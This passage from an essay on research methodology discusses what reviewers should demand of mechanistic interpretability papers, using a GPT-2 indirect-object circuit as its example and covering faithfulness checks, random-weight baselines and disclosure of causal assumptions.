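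The distinction exempts fewer papers from baseline comparisons than it seems to. Google DeepMind thinks most of the field's contributions to safety are about methods, because facts about today's models will seldom apply directly to future ones. The team discovered that models represent which people and things they recognise, and it values this discovery mainly as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration. That conclusion is about a method, so by the team's own rule it calls for a comparison with other ways of exploring.

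### One circuit paper, five standards

Suppose researchers submit a paper saying that fifteen attention heads form GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification. The table lists what reviewers might require, with rough estimates of the effort involved.

| Requirement | What the researchers must do | Cost | Errors it catches | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on the circuit | Measure faithfulness in several ways on fresh prompts, and compare with random circuits of the same size | Minutes to hours of computing | Circuits that work only on chosen prompts or do no better than random ones | Circuits that give the right outputs by a different mechanism |
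| A known network | Run the same discovery method on networks with known circuits | Little, if suitable networks exist | Methods that miss true connections or add false ones | Mistakes that occur only on ordinary models |
| Stated assumptions | Say what must be true for the experiments to support the claim, and test at least one assumption | A page of text and an experiment | Claims that go beyond the evidence | False assumptions that nobody tests |
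| A prediction | Predict something surprising about the model's answers, such as an input that will fool it | Mostly thought | Explanations too vague to be wrong | Wrong explanations that make the same prediction |
| A tested action | Use the circuit for some practical purpose and beat the baselines | Training and comparing several models | Claims of usefulness that don't hold up | Wrong explanations that happen to help |

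The last requirement is the only one that could exclude a paper whose explanation is entirely correct because nobody has found a use for the explanation.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) describes software that automates many of the checks in the first row. Its developers used six discovery methods on this task. Finding a circuit and measuring its faithfulness in two ways took between 25 seconds and 55 minutes, so reviewers can reasonably demand these checks for a model this small.

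The CD-T method scored 0.89 on one measure of faithfulness and a perfect 1.00 on the other, yet its fifteen top-ranked parts included none of the fifteen heads that earlier research had identified. Its developers take this as evidence that a faithful circuit can differ from the established one. But the circuits they scored apparently kept about 70% of the model's parts, so they may have included many of the established heads further down the ranking. Reviewers should ask for the faithfulness of the fifteen top-ranked parts on their own, since those are the parts the paper describes.

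Comparisons between discovery methods also depend on how researchers set the size of the circuits. In *CircuitKIT*, EAP with integrated gradients scored 1.00 and 0.70 on the two measures, while ACDC scored 0.21 and 0.04. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the reverse on a different task. In the larger models they tested, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from EAP with integrated gradients recovered 2–15%. Each team suggests that its procedure for setting the size put the losing method at a disadvantage. If a paper's main contribution is a new discovery method, one win over an older method is therefore weak evidence that the new method is better.

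The researchers might also claim that all fifteen heads are necessary. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard check of removing each part in turn to see whether the circuit gets worse. This takes fifteen tests. But if either of two heads can do the other's job, the check wrongly suggests that the circuit needs neither. Testing every combination would reveal this, but it takes 32,767 tests, and each further head roughly doubles the number.

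The requirement to state assumptions comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026). For a circuit, one such assumption is that the intervention didn't activate a route the model doesn't normally use. In the invented film-review model described earlier, an intervention changed the verdict through such a route, and someone looking only at the good score would have missed this. Lin and Liu examined ten papers, including the original GPT-2 circuit paper, and found that none had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. They had chosen these papers to illustrate their case, and one person judged them. In a larger audit, two people judged 30 papers from their abstracts and basic details, which can't establish what the full papers contain.

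### Choosing a baseline for a circuit

A practical test can mislead reviewers if it has the wrong baselines. The developers of *CircuitKIT* fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights to answer yes-or-no questions. In one version they changed only the 30% of weights that a circuit marked as most important. In another they changed a random 30%, and in a third they changed all of them. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better and was 11.05 before the fine-tuning. With a circuit from EAP with integrated gradients, the results were:

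| Weights changed | Accuracy | Perplexity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chosen by the circuit | 67.0% | 12.0 |
| 30% chosen at random | 66.3% | 13.9 |
| All | 66.3% | 20.6 |

If researchers had compared the circuit only with ordinary fine-tuning, they could have reported that it let them teach the model a task with little damage to its other abilities. But the random selection gave most of the same protection, and in tests of some other circuits, random selection protected slightly more than the circuit did. Across 16 comparisons, choosing weights by circuit made no difference to accuracy on average. The benefit came from changing fewer weights. Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, the baselines that the actionability checklist mentions, wouldn't have shown this, so a paper that recommends acting on particular parts of a model should also test randomly chosen parts.

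A faithful circuit can also be a poor guide to which parts of a model to delete. When the developers ranked the same model's parts in ten ways to decide which 30% to delete, the rankings that gave more faithful circuits tended to preserve less of its accuracy (a correlation of −0.78). That figure comes from one model and one task in a larger audit. The direction of the correlation varied between tasks, and the developers warn against generalising from this result. Still, reviewers who required successful deletion for publication might have rejected some of the more faithful circuits.

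Practical success doesn't make the other standards unnecessary either. Lan and colleagues argue that someone still has to define "steering well" and check that the benchmark resembles real use. They are answering the objection that a method that steers a model well needs no further checking.

The requirements should fit the claim. If the researchers say only that fifteen heads reproduce the behaviour, checks on the circuit are enough. If they say how GPT-2 performs the task, they should also state their assumptions and make a prediction that could fail. They should have to beat baselines if they recommend the circuit for a practical purpose or their discovery method to other researchers.

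Even careful review before publication will miss problems. Lan and colleagues point out that two of the conflicting explanations of how small networks perform group operations had passed peer review. They want a public platform where researchers can attach failed replications, criticisms and small follow-up experiments to a paper at any time. Hua's discovery that deleting gendered words could compete with SHIFT is the kind of result they have in mind. It was too small for its own paper, but anyone considering SHIFT would want to know about it.
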